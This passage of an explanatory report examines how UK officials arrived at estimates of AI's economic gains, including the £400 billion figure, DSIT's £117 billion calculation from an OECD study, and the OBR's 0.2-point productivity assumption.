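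Clifford had been much more careful about a narrower problem, the shortage of AI specialists. In the Action Plan he called estimates of that shortage "imprecise and outdated" and recommended that the government measure it properly. The government agreed and gave Skills England part of the work, due in spring 2025. By the autumn the agency was publicising a £400 billion gap across the whole workforce, although the figure did not measure such a gap.

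DSIT's later example for its training scheme is worth a little over £7.5 billion a year. Better training could achieve more than short courses, but the gains would have to be more than fifty times larger to justify the £400 billion figure.

### Both figures on 28 January 2026

Three months later, on 28 January 2026, DSIT expanded the training scheme, AI Skills Boost, and raised its target from 7.5 million workers to 10 million. On the same day, it published the explainer describing the method behind its lower range.

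In the UK government's press release *Free AI training for all*, DSIT wrote that wider adoption could unlock "up to £140 billion in annual economic output". It gave the top of the lower estimate's range but not the bottom or the central value, and did not name the year. Officials had presented the £47 billion figure in much the same way a year earlier, when they chose the most favourable scenario and put "up to" in front of it.

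The old figure appeared on the same page, in statements from companies that supported the scheme. Maureen Costello of Google Cloud wrote that training was key to a productivity boost "worth over £400 billion in growth by 2030". Sue Duke of LinkedIn wrote that AI could add "productive capacity gains of more than £400 billion". Duke gave no date or source, so she may have meant a different estimate. DSIT published the companies' claims beneath its own much lower number without explaining the difference.

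Phil Smith, the chair of Skills England, also contributed a statement without a figure to DSIT's release. But in an article published the same day on a UK government blog, he wrote that a lack of digital and AI skills was holding the country back from "capitalising on AI's potential to add £400 billion to the economy by 2030". He cited no source and omitted the "up to" that his agency had used in October.

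The government therefore promoted the scheme with two estimates for the same year on the same day, and the larger was almost three times the top of the smaller range. Nothing suggests this was deliberate. Skills England had a sentence about £400 billion left over from its October report, and probably nobody told its staff that DSIT had stopped using the number.

Ministers' statements do not help explain the overlap. Jacqui Smith, the skills minister, gave no figure in her comments for the October release, and neither did Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, in hers for the January release. After the Action Plan, almost all traceable official uses of the £400 billion figure come from Skills England.

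### Later uses in 2026

The lower figure also began to change. In her 2026 speech at the AI Adoption Summit, Chancellor Rachel Reeves said AI could mean up to £140 billion of additional output "by 2035". The government's June policy paper on AI in industry kept the original date of 2030.

According to the UK government's explainer, productivity is 13.5% higher by 2034 in the rapid-adoption scenario that produces the £140 billion. On a baseline of about £3 trillion, that is a gain of around £410 billion. Reeves moved the date five years later but kept the £140 billion, which is about a third of what her own government's fastest scenario implies. DSIT's method can produce Public First's £400 billion, but only with rapid adoption and about four years later than Public First expected.

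The last official use of the higher figure that can be found is in another article by Phil Smith, *Supporting UK businesses and the workforce with AI adoption* (2026), on the website Business and Industry. Smith wrote that AI adoption could boost the economy "by up to £400 billion by 2030". The article has no exact date, but Smith referred to the January launch in the past tense, and the page was online by 12 May 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, WIRED reported that Skills England was still publishing the old figure four months after ministers had the new one. WIRED may have been referring to Smith's article.

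Smith cited the Action Plan for the number, as his agency had done in October. This time the footnote listed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) as the plan's author. It no longer mentioned Clifford, Public First or Google, so a reader who trusted it would have concluded that the £400 billion was DSIT's own estimate.

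## The OECD study behind the government's estimate

DSIT's own estimate, the lower range, uses growth rates from four economists at the OECD. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI could add to labour productivity in each G7 country over ten years. The paper came out in June 2025, four months before DSIT first used the results. The UK government's explainer attributes the numbers to the organisation ("The OECD estimates"), but the economists warn that the paper does not necessarily represent the OECD's official views.

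Unlike Public First, the economists published their inputs. They apply the task-based formula described earlier to each sector separately:

gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × adoption rate = productivity gain after ten years

### The three inputs

The study uses a gain of 30% per task, drawn from much the same experiments that Public First cited. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that keeps most of the method, puts the gains at between 14% and 56%, with professional writing and business consulting at 40% to 45%. The 30% is the average of the three most precisely estimated results. The economists chose this fairly cautious figure in case researchers had mostly tested AI where it works well. They then applied it to every exposed task in every industry, whether or not anyone had run an experiment there.

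The OECD economists took their measure of task exposure from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2024). *GPTs are GPTs* rates the tasks in O*NET, the American database that Public First also used, and counts a task as exposed if AI would let someone do it at least 50% faster. Public First had a language model classify the tasks. Eloundou and colleagues tried that too, but the model's answers were somewhat sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so the OECD economists used the human ratings instead.

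A task has to go at least 50% faster to count, but the model then uses a gain of only 30%. If the raters were right, the model understates the gain. The lower figure makes more sense if it allows for raters who were too optimistic.

In finance, ICT, publishing and professional services, between 50% and 80% of tasks are exposed. In agriculture, mining and construction, the share is about 10% to 30%. The lower number in each range is for a language model on its own, and the higher one is for a language model with extra software built around it.

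For the adoption rate, the economists count only firms that use AI in their core business, such as making goods or serving customers. A firm whose staff occasionally draft an email with a chatbot does not count. This definition gives a much lower rate than counting any use of AI. In Europe in 2024, about 14% of firms used AI in some way, but only about 3% used it in core functions.

The study assumes that AI adoption will follow the path of older technologies in the United States. Ten years after a user-friendly version appeared, electricity had reached 23% of firms, and computers and the internet 40%. Mobile phones had reached 60% of individuals, a measure used because no data exist for firms. The mobile phone path is the fastest but also the weakest precedent, because buying a phone is much easier than reorganising a company. It may still turn out to be the right one. Official surveys show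 that business use of AI grew by about half between 2024 and 2025 in both the EU and the United States, and Filippucci and colleagues calculate that growth along such a curve would bring adoption to about 60% in ten years.

The UK's starting point is also uncertain, because British survey data were missing or too different from other countries' data. The economists instead predicted current UK adoption from the country's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries, and DSIT read the figure off a chart as 5%. The economists then applied the same S-curve to every country from its own starting point, so an error at the start grows. Suppose the medium curve eventually levels off at 100%. A country that starts at 5% and reaches 47% after ten years would reach only 34% if it had really started at 3%, and its productivity gain would be more than a quarter smaller.

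Adoption also depends on policy. In a model fitted to the UK, Bellon and colleagues found that halving regulatory constraints and expanding the supply of AI skills could together raise the output gains by two thirds.

### Adding up the sectors

To get from sector gains to a gain for the whole economy, the economists use Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. If a sector produces 10% of an economy's value added and becomes 5% more productive, total factor productivity in the whole economy rises by about 0.5%. The calculation doesn't require tracing who buys from whom, because when a software firm cuts its costs and its customers pay less, the saving is already counted in the firm's own gain. The theorem holds for small changes in an economy with efficient markets and is an approximation otherwise.

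The table applies it to a simplified UK in the medium scenario, where 47% of firms have adopted AI. The 23% is the study's figure for the share of the economy in the five most exposed sectors, and 80% is the top of its range for their exposure. The 40% for everything else is a guess made for the example.

| | Share of the economy | Tasks exposed | Sector gain over ten years | Contribution to the total |
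|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most exposed sectors | 23% | 80% | 11.3% | 2.6% |
| Everything else | 77% | 40% | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| Whole economy | 100% | 49% | | 6.9% |

The 6.9% is a gain in total factor productivity. Multiplying it by 1.5 gives a labour productivity gain of 10.4%, close to the 10.1% that DSIT derived from the study's actual medium result.

The 1.5 multiplier represents capital deepening, the extra investment that also accounts for most of the gain in the IMF's model. Firms keep investing until capital has grown in step with output. If workers receive two thirds of national income, labour productivity rises 1.5 times as much as total factor productivity. Filippucci and colleagues call the multiplier a "simplistic assumption". With this multiplier, a third of the growth estimated in DSIT's source comes from investment that firms would have to make within the decade. Without that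 investment, the medium result for the UK would be about 0.65 percentage points a year instead of 0.97.

Hulten's rule also uses each sector's current share of the economy, and those shares change. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025) describes earlier work on the United States, where makers of computers and electronics became about nine times as productive between 1995 and 2007, yet their share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. Prices fell so far that buyers spent a smaller share of their money on computers. The same could happen to legal or accounting services if AI makes them much cheaper and clients don't want much more of them. A larger share of spending would then go to sectors such as care and construction, which AI helps less, and total growth would be lower than the sum in the table.

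Economists call this Baumol's growth disease, after William Baumol. It is worse when people cannot easily change sectors, because the sectors that AI speeds up then produce more than customers want and their prices fall further. How much worse depends on how uneven the gains are. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), the original study of the United States, found that the drag could reduce the total gain if AI's benefits stayed concentrated in a few knowledge-intensive services. Newer estimates by the same economists suggest that the drag stays small. The published description of the UK scenarios lists only the three inputs, so DSIT's figures apparently include no deduction for the drag.

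### Why the UK does better than most of the G7

| Scenario | Older technology | UK adoption in 2034 | AI assumed | Extra UK productivity growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | 30% | Language models of 2023 | 0.39 |
| Medium | Computers and the internet | 47% | The same models with added software | 0.97 |
| Rapid | Mobile phones | 60% | The same models with added software | 1.27 |

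Only the United States has a similar projected gain. In Italy and Japan the range is 0.2 to 0.8 points. The five most exposed sectors make up about 23% of the British economy and a quarter of the American one, but only around 15% in Japan, Italy and Germany, which rely more on manufacturing or on personal services. Projected adoption is also higher in the UK, the United States, Canada and Germany than in France, Italy and Japan, where the economists expect 15% to 50% of firms to use AI in 2034.

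Of these two advantages, adoption probably matters more. Filippucci and colleagues recalculated their 2026 results as if every country adopted AI as widely as the United States. In the countries with the smallest gains, the gain rose from about 0.1 points a year to about 0.7. The UK's good result therefore depends heavily on adoption, the one input the economists had to predict for it.

A large service sector can also be a weakness. The five most exposed sectors account for about 40% of British exports, and AI will lower the prices that foreign competitors charge for the same services. The follow-up paper tests what happens to a country that does not adopt AI while all others do. Such a country benefits from cheaper imports but loses export sales, and real income per person in the median OECD country grows only about 0.03 percentage points a year faster than it would have without AI.

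### Which AI the scenarios assume

DSIT and BCG describe the study in contradictory ways. According to DSIT's explainer, "no significant uplift in AI capabilities is assumed". BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* says BCG's estimates are lower than the OECD's comparable UK scenarios because those scenarios "assume expanded future AI capabilities".

DSIT is closer to the truth. None of the three scenarios includes a better underlying model than those available in 2023. The medium and rapid scenarios do use a measure called "expanded capabilities", which may have misled BCG, but Filippucci and colleagues define it as the large language models of 2023 with additional software built on top, such as a program that lets a model search a company's files.

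BCG does have a point, though, because in 2026 the economists described the wider measure as more forward-looking and better suited to the pace at which language models are improving. So they treat it as a rough allowance for progress, even though it covers only what raters in 2023 thought added software could do.

DSIT's explainer mentions the software only in passing, but the estimate relies heavily on it. Raising adoption from 30% to 47% would by itself lift the UK's extra growth from 0.39 points to roughly 0.6. The rest of the increase to 0.97 comes from the additional tasks the software makes possible. DSIT's central estimate therefore depends on companies building such tools as well as using them, which is a much safer assumption now than it was in 2023.

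### Similar arithmetic, very different answers

The OECD economists adapted their formula from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, whose estimate for the United States is about a tenth of their result for the UK. Acemoglu (2024) argued that the effect on total factor productivity is the share of tasks that AI automates multiplied by the average cost saving. He put the share at 4.6% and the saving at about 14%, which gives a gain of 0.66% over a decade.

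The difference is easiest to explain by comparing his inputs with those in the OECD economists' 2024 study, which also covers the United States. The exposure figures in the last two columns are approximations worked back from that study's results.

| Input | Acemoglu | OECD study, low adoption | OECD study, high adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per exposed task | 14% | 30% | 30% |
| Tasks exposed | 20% | 36% | 50% |
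| Share of those tasks where AI is used | 23% | 23% | 40% |
| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.66% | 2.5% | 6% |

The high-adoption result is about nine times Acemoglu's. Higher exposure accounts for a factor of 2.5, a larger gain per task for 2.1 and higher adoption for 1.7. Both studies took their exposure estimates from Eloundou and colleagues, but Acemoglu used a narrower measure that did not count what added software could do.

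Acemoglu and the OECD economists drew different gains per task from similar experimental results. Acemoglu averaged two experiments and got a labour saving of 27%, while the OECD economists used 30%. Acemoglu then scaled his figure down because labour is only a little over half the cost of the tasks. The OECD economists apply the full saving, reasoning that someone who finishes early also frees up a computer and a desk. That is reasonable if the firm uses the desk for more work, but if it doesn't, the rent stays the same and Acemoglu's treatment is better. The OECD model also applies a 1.5 multiplier, which turns a 30% speed-up into a 45% gain in labour productivity for the work concerned. Counting only labour's two-thirds share before applying the multiplier would lower the UK's medium result to about 0.65.

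Acemoglu's argument about adoption has weakened. His 23% comes from research on how many computer vision tasks firms could profitably automate within ten years, which depends on the price of AI. Filippucci and colleagues cite evidence that the quality-adjusted price of AI models fell by about 80% in two years. Acemoglu's other main argument does not depend on price. He expects smaller gains on tasks that depend on context and judgement, because the experiments tested tasks where it is easy to tell whether the result is good, such as answering a routine customer query.

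In *AI and Growth*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) used Acemoglu's formula with other published values. Their results range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of total factor productivity growth a year, with a median of 0.68, so the formula can produce almost any estimate in the debate. The experiments differ too little to explain such a wide range, so most of it must come from differences in how much of the economy's work AI is assumed to affect.

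Goldman Sachs's estimate was higher still, with AI adding almost 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States. Its economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani (2023) started from studies of companies that had adopted AI, where workers' productivity grew about 2.6 percentage points a year faster than before. Over ten years that compounds to 29%, close to the OECD's 30%, but it applies to a worker's whole output instead of only the exposed tasks. Goldman's ten years also begin once adoption is widespread, whereas in the OECD's medium scenario more than half of British firms have still not adopted AI after ten years. Goldman's figure is therefore a poor guide to 2030, though it may be a fair guess for a later decade.

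The OECD economists have since revised their work both upward and downward. Their 2026 trade paper counts only the gains from future increases in adoption. They say their earlier papers counted the gains from all expected adoption, including by firms that already used AI. For the UK, subtracting the 5% of firms that had adopted AI by 2024 would lower the medium result from 0.97 to about 0.87.

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity growth, compared with 0.6 in their 2024 estimate. Their *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”* reviews seven experiments with an average gain of 37%. Using 37% instead of 30% would raise the 2024 estimate only to about 0.74, so they presumably expect wider adoption or exposure as well.

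### How much newer AI changes the result

The raters who scored task exposure had the language models of 2023 in mind, and most of the experiments tested tools of that generation or older. These tools were mainly assistants that drafted text or suggested code while a person did the rest. As of late 2026, AI agents can complete some projects from start to finish.

One measure of this is the Remote Labor Index, which tracks how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the company's model Claude Fable 5.2.

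Such progress could raise exposure in the OECD formula, but the sectors that do this kind of work were already near the top of the scale. In the simplified UK economy above, raising exposure in the five most exposed sectors from 80% to 100% would increase the total gain by less than a tenth.

The gain per task has much more room to grow. Suppose a firm could hand 41.3% of its projects to an agent, knew in advance which ones would succeed, and spent no time checking the work. Its staff could then produce the same output in 59% of the hours, a productivity gain of 70%. The same calculation with the 2025 score gives less than 3%. If the gain in the five most exposed sectors is 70% instead of 30%, and the rest of the example is unchanged, extra growth rises from about 1 percentage point a year to about 1.5. That is more than in DSIT's rapid scenario, even with adoption still at the medium pace.

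The 70% is on the high side, because nobody knows in advance which projects an agent will get right, and finding out takes a skilled person's time. Freelance projects done at a computer are also a poor guide to nursing or bricklaying. If the gains were this uneven, other sectors would also hold back overall growth more. Still, the 30% now looks low for office work, and the OECD economists' own review of newer experiments supports this.

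The formula leaves out AI's ability to speed up research, as well as new products. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) include the effect on research in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* and conclude that AI is already making a material difference to official US productivity figures. Part of their evidence is the contribution of software and software research, a broader category than AI. The economist Alex Imas reached a similar view from newer data. He had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains seen in experiments were not yet visible in national statistics, but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the US figures.

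Better AI has less effect on the adoption rate, because although it gives firms more reason to adopt, they still have to reorganise their work, train people and sort out their data. Filippucci and colleagues cite 2025 research in which many firms were trying out AI but few had moved beyond pilot projects. For this reason they kept the medium scenario as their central case, even though the growth in adoption so far fits the rapid one.

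## How the government calculated £120 billion

The OECD study gives an average growth rate for the decade to 2034. DSIT wanted a figure for 2030, six years into that decade, so it had to decide how much of the gain would occur by then. In the medium scenario, it assumed about two fifths. This assumption is DSIT's main contribution to the result, since almost everything else comes from the OECD or official forecasts.

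### The medium scenario, step by step

The UK government's explainer sets out the calculation in five equations, starting with adoption. In the medium scenario, 5% of British firms use AI in 2024 and 47% in 2034, so adoption has to multiply by 9.4 in ten years. DSIT assumed that it grows by the same factor every year, about 1.25. Six of the ten years will have passed by 2030, which gives:

5% × (47 ÷ 5)^(6/10) = 19.2%

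On this curve, adoption reaches 7.8% in 2026 and 12.3% in 2028. It rises by almost 28 percentage points between 2030 and 2034, about twice the increase between 2024 and 2030.

The next equation expresses the 2030 rate as a share of the final one:

19.2% ÷ 47% = 40.8%

DSIT then turned the OECD's annual growth rate into a total for the decade. An extra 0.97% a year, compounded over ten years, comes to:

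1.0097^10 − 1 = 10.1%

To find the gain in 2030, DSIT assumed that productivity rises in proportion to adoption. If adoption in 2030 is 40.8% of its final level, the economy has 40.8% of its final gain:

10.1% × 40.8% = 4.1%

The last equation applies this percentage to the baseline for 2030:

4.1% × £2,840 billion = £117 billion

Anyone who multiplies the rounded figures will get £116 billion, so DSIT must have kept the decimals until the end.

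DSIT does not mention inflation. Its baseline grows by 1.7% a year, which would be very low if it included inflation, so the £117 billion is presumably in 2024 prices. With inflation of 2% a year, the same gain would be about £132 billion in 2030 prices.

The five equations can be combined into one:

gain in 2030 = ten-year gain × (adoption in 2024 ÷ adoption in 2034)^0.4 × baseline

The power is 0.4 because four of the ten years remain after 2030. In this form of the method, somewhat oddly, raising the 2034 adoption rate without changing the ten-year gain lowers the 2030 figure, because more of the adoption then comes after 2030.

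### The slow and rapid scenarios

DSIT published a worked example only for the medium scenario, but it gave the inputs for all three. Applying the same equations to those inputs gives the following results.

| | Slow | Medium | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption in 2024 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Adoption in 2034 | 30% | 47% | 60% |
| Growth in adoption each year | 20% | 25% | 28% |
| Adoption in 2030 | 14.7% | 19.2% | 22.2% |
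| 2030 adoption as a share of 2034 adoption | 48.8% | 40.8% | 37.0% |
| Extra productivity growth (percentage points a year) | 0.39 | 0.97 | 1.27 |
| Productivity gain after ten years | 4.0% | 10.1% | 13.5% |
| Productivity gain in 2030 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Extra GVA in 2030 | £55bn | £117bn | £141bn |

Rounded to two significant figures, the three results are £55 billion, £120 billion and £140 billion, which match the range and the "central adoption estimate" in Narayan's answer.

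There is no sign of a newer calculation. The UK government's landing page, *AI Skills Boost explainer* (2026), listed no revisions as of May, and the June policy paper on AI in industry still referred readers to the explainer for the method. A newer calculation could still exist, because Narayan did not name the explainer as his source and DSIT had promised to update its analysis as new evidence emerged.

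### Why faster adoption makes little difference by 2030

Adoption in the rapid scenario is one and a half times as high as in the slow one in 2030, and twice as high in 2034. The gap widens over time because all three scenarios start at 5% adoption but have different growth rates of 20%, 25% and 28%. In 2030, adoption is three percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the medium one, and GVA is £24 billion higher.

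The difference between the slow and medium scenarios is larger, at £62 billion, but more than half of it comes from the software built around language models, which only the medium and rapid scenarios include. If firms adopted AI at the slow pace but had that software, the equations would give about £90 billion instead of £55 billion. Changing only the speed of adoption therefore gives a range of roughly £90 billion to £141 billion.

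The scenarios are much further apart in 2034, the last year they cover. If the baseline keeps growing at the same pace, the gains that year are about £120 billion, £310 billion and £410 billion. Even slow adoption would then produce the £120 billion in Narayan's answer, but in 2034 rather than 2030. Ministers could make a stronger case for how much depends on adoption with the 2034 figures than with the 2030 ones.

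### What "data investment" refers to

In his reply to Spencer, Narayan named "data investment" alongside AI adoption as a source of the extra productivity growth, which he put at 0.4 to 1.3 points, but none of DSIT's five equations includes spending on data. Earlier official statements attributed the same range to AI alone. In parliamentary answers, Baroness Lloyd attributed it to AI adoption in November 2025 and to widespread adoption "through automation and augmentation" in April 2026. The UK government's June paper also mentions only adoption.

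Narayan, or the officials who drafted his answer, may have meant the work firms have to do on their data before they can use AI. The June paper calls poor data a "systemic constraint to AI adoption". A company whose customer records sit in six incompatible systems, for example, has to merge them before an AI system can make much use of them. If that is what he meant, data investment is part of the cost of adoption, and mentioning it would not change the range.

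The phrase could also refer to data investment, which the government measures separately. *Data investment in the UK, 2024* puts the total at £287 billion to £303 billion in 2024, or 11% to 12% of GVA, up from 9% to 10% in 2009. These figures measure how much organisations invest in data, not how much more productive it makes them. If Narayan had added a gain from this investment to the gain from AI, his range should have been higher than Lloyd's, but the two are identical.

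The word "adoption" in "central adoption estimate" adds to the confusion because it could suggest that data investment brings a further gain on top of the £120 billion. DSIT's arithmetic does not support that reading, since the adoption scenarios alone produce the central value and both ends of the range. The most likely explanation is imprecise wording.

### Other ways to spread the gain over the decade

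DSIT could have chosen a different path for the gains between 2024 and 2034. The table keeps DSIT's ten-year gains and baseline and changes only the timing. Only the first row is DSIT's own result.

| How the gain builds up | Slow (£bn) | Medium (£bn) | Rapid (£bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT's method | 55 | 117 | 141 |
| Same extra growth every year | 67 | 169 | 223 |
| Adoption follows an S-curve | 59 | 136 | 180 |
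| DSIT's curve, without the adoption already present in 2024 | 44 | 97 | 120 |
| S-curve, without the adoption already present in 2024 | 48 | 118 | 161 |

The second row shows the result of taking the OECD's growth rates literally. If AI adds 0.97% to productivity every year from 2024, the gain after six years is 6.0%, or £169 billion. Official statements can be read this way because they quote the annual growth rates and the sum for 2030 as equivalents. The two are equivalent only with DSIT's timing, in which AI adds an average of about 0.7 percentage points a year until 2030, for a gain of 4.1%, and about 1.4 points a year afterwards, to reach 10.1% by 2034.

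DSIT was right not to spread the gain evenly, because adoption of a new technology usually starts slowly. But it assumed growth at a constant percentage rate, which keeps accelerating until 2034, whereas the OECD economists used an S-curve. The third row assumes an S-curve that levels off at 100% of firms. Adoption in 2030 is then 22.3% in the medium scenario instead of 19.2%, and the gain is £136 billion. A curve that levels off below 100% would rise earlier on its way to 47%, so the gain in 2030 would be larger still.

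DSIT's choice of 25% annual growth also looks cautious, because surveys in the EU and the United States found that adoption grew by about half in a single year. If British adoption had grown that fast in 2025 and by 25% a year after that, the medium result would be £141 billion. However, the surveys count any use of AI, and casual use may be spreading faster than the core use counted in the OECD's 5% figure.

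The adoption already present in 2024 pushes the estimate the other way, upward. DSIT's formula counts a firm that adopted AI before 2024 the same way as one that adopts in 2029. Applied to 2024 itself, the medium scenario gives a gain of 1.1%, or £28 billion. But DSIT's baseline starts from measured GVA for 2024, which already includes the early adopters' gains, so the formula counts those gains twice.

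Counting only the growth in adoption after 2024 removes this overlap. Adoption rises by 14.2 points between 2024 and 2030, which is 33.8% of the total 42-point rise. The same share of the ten-year gain is worth £97 billion. This calculation attributes the whole 10.1% to firms that adopt after 2024. The OECD economists' later approach also excludes existing users from the ten-year gain, which lowers the result to about £87 billion.

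In the medium scenario, the effects of the S-curve and the subtraction almost cancel out, and making both changes gives £118 billion, within £1 billion of DSIT's figure. The central estimate is therefore more robust than it appears from the individual tests, though partly by luck. The two changes also widen the range to between £48 billion and £161 billion, because the choice of curve matters most when adoption is rapid.

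### Numbers read from a chart

According to a footnote, DSIT inferred the adoption rates from a figure in the OECD paper. Reading a value off a chart can easily introduce an error of a percentage point, and an error in the 2024 rate affects the result much more than an error in the 2034 rate. If the chart shows 4% for 2024, the medium result falls to £107 billion, and if it shows 6%, the result rises to £126 billion. Misreading the 2034 rate by three percentage points in either direction would change the result by only about £3 billion.

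DSIT used the growth rates to two decimal places, and could have avoided this problem by asking the OECD for the numbers behind the chart.

The adoption rate is also a share of firms, not of output. If the firms that adopt early are larger than average, the gain arrives sooner than DSIT's method implies. For example, if firms using AI produce 30% of the country's output in 2030 and 60% in 2034, half of the ten-year gain would arrive by 2030, and the medium result would be £144 billion. There is some reason to expect early adopters to be larger. The June paper cites Office for National Statistics research showing that the best-managed firms are about ten times as likely to adopt AI, and well-managed firms tend to be bigger and more productive.

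On the other hand, DSIT's estimate could be too high because it assumes that a firm benefits as soon as it adopts AI. A company that buys an AI system in January may spend most of the year training staff and changing how they work. If the benefit took a year to arrive, the gain in 2030 would depend on adoption in 2029, which is 15.3% in the medium scenario, and would be about £94 billion.

### Hours, investment and costs

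DSIT assumed that AI would not change total hours worked. Each 1% fall in hours would reduce the medium result by almost £30 billion, and a 4% fall would eliminate it. Hours could also rise, for instance if AI helped people with disabilities or caring duties into work. DSIT did not try to estimate either effect. Doing so would have required forecasting how many people AI will put out of work and how quickly they will find other jobs, and economists have little agreement on either question.

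The result also depends on extra investment, which accounts for a third of the OECD's growth rate. Without it, the medium gain in 2030 would be about £78 billion. DSIT scaled the OECD's figure with adoption, and so assumed that each firm makes the extra investment as soon as it starts using AI.

GVA is "gross" because statisticians measure it before deducting wear and tear, so the £117 billion includes output that firms need just to replace ageing computers. The country's gain in living standards would be somewhat smaller than that figure.

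Payments for AI services, however, do reduce the buyer's GVA. A law firm that pays a monthly fee for an AI assistant deducts the fee from its own value added. If the supplier is British, total UK GVA doesn't fall, because the fee adds to the supplier's value added, but if the supplier is American, most of the money leaves the UK. If British firms paid foreign suppliers £10 billion a year, or about £300 for each of the UK's roughly 33 million workers, the medium gain would fall from £117 billion to £107 billion. DSIT made no such deduction, although most of the leading AI models come from American companies.

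### Gains already in the baseline

The £2,840 billion baseline does not have to be very accurate for this purpose. If the economy did not grow at all between 2024 and 2030, the medium gain would still be £106 billion.

The contents of the baseline matter more. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Fiscal Policy* (2025), the Treasury minister Emma Reynolds explained that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), whose forecasts DSIT used, makes an assumption about long-run productivity growth. If that assumption already allows for some benefit from AI, the baseline is not an economy without AI. Suppose the forecast for 2030 includes £20 billion of gains from AI. DSIT's estimate of AI's total effect would hardly change, but only about £97 billion of it would be additional to the official forecast. A minister who added the full £117 billion to the forecast, or relied on tax from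 it, would be counting the same £20 billion twice.

### The case for DSIT's method

Readers can reproduce DSIT's range with a calculator in a few minutes, including the two scenarios the explainer does not work through. This lets critics work out how much each objection would change the £117 billion estimate. Outsiders cannot reproduce Public First's £400 billion, so its critics mostly have to guess at the calculation behind it.

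DSIT also does not seem to have been aiming for a large number, since it could easily have produced a higher one from the same study. Compounding the OECD's growth rate over six years, as many people would have done, would have given £169 billion, but DSIT used an adoption curve that delays most of the gain until after 2030. Some of its other choices were generous, such as counting existing users and ignoring costs.

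DSIT described the estimate as "highly uncertain" where it presented the result, and Narayan called it "hugely uncertain". The press release that accompanied the explainer did not include this warning. DSIT published the method three months after it published the range, in a document about training.

The method cannot justify a figure as precise as "£117 billion". With the OECD's medium growth rate unchanged, most of the tests above give results between £80 billion and £170 billion. That range comes only from the steps DSIT added, so it leaves out the larger doubts about the OECD's own inputs. A fair description of the estimate would be "around £100 billion, if the OECD's medium scenario is right".

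### The separate £7.5 billion for AI training

The same explainer gives a much smaller estimate for the AI Skills Boost training scheme itself, a little over £7.5 billion a year if 10 million workers each produce 1% more. Ten million people are about 30% of the workforce, so a 1% increase in their output raises national output by about 0.3%. The calculation doesn't use an adoption curve or anything from the OECD study.

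The £7.5 billion should not be added to the £117 billion because the two figures probably overlap. Adoption makes firms more productive partly because workers learn to use AI well. DSIT did not estimate the size of the overlap. The January press release was about the training scheme, but its £140 billion figure is not the value of the training. It is more than eighteen times the £7.5 billion that DSIT estimated the courses could achieve.

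Little direct evidence supports the assumed 1%. DSIT cites IMF research in which British workers with AI skills earn about 7.5% to 8% more than others in the same occupation. DSIT was right not to use 7.5% in its own calculation. That would give £58 billion a year, more than the gain for the whole economy in the slow scenario. People with AI skills may earn more for other reasons, such as experience or general ability, and an introductory online course is unlikely to give a beginner the same skills.

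The calculation also assumes that the scheme reaches all 10 million workers. By January 2026 the companies involved had reported 1,001,147 completed courses, and by April the total was over 1.7 million. These totals count courses, so someone who took three counts three times, and the January total includes training that the companies gave their own staff. If every course completed by April had gone to a different worker, and each worker became 1% more productive, the scheme would be adding about £1.3 billion a year.

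## What the official budget forecasts assume about AI

DSIT took its baseline for 2030 from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has since published its own estimate for AI. The OBR expects AI to add 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth by about 2030. In DSIT's medium scenario, AI adds roughly four times as much in 2030.

### Why this estimate affects tax and spending

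The OBR, created in 2010, forecasts the economy and the public finances independently of ministers. At each Budget it judges whether the government has a better-than-even chance of meeting its fiscal targets. The main target is a current budget surplus in 2029-30, meaning that revenue exceeds day-to-day spending. If the OBR expects slower growth, it also expects less tax revenue, and the Chancellor may have to raise taxes or cut spending to meet the target.

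DSIT's £117 billion is a departmental scenario, so doubling it would not change any tax rate or budget. Ministers also cannot put the figure into the official forecast themselves. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the Chancellor would request a scenario in which AI speeds up productivity, the minister Emma Reynolds replied that estimates of AI's impact "are for the OBR", according to HM Treasury's *Economic Situation* (2025).

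The November 2025 Budget showed how much such a judgement can matter. Thwaites and Christensen (2025), in *Trend setters*, had warned a month earlier that the government would probably have to raise taxes, partly because of what the OBR would assume about productivity. In its November *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), the OBR cut its forecast for medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. It calculated that this change alone could have reduced revenue by about £16 billion in 2029-30, although higher wages and inflation more than offset the loss.

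### Why the OBR expects only 0.2 points

The OBR cut its productivity growth forecast because the recovery it had expected never came. On the figures it had at the time, output per hour grew by 2.1% a year between 1998 and 2007, by 0.6% in the 2010s and by 0.4% from 2020 to 2024. It concluded that much of the weakness was lasting, citing stagnating trade, an ageing population that needs more care workers, and the fading contribution of finance, manufacturing and technology, which had driven growth before 2008.

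The OBR still expected some improvement because the effects of past shocks would fade, planning reforms would help, and AI would begin to raise productivity. AI's contribution would grow as more firms adopted it, reaching 0.2 percentage points by the end of the five-year forecast. The OBR thought this would probably be a smaller boost than computers and the internet gave before 2008, and said both its size and timing were significantly uncertain.

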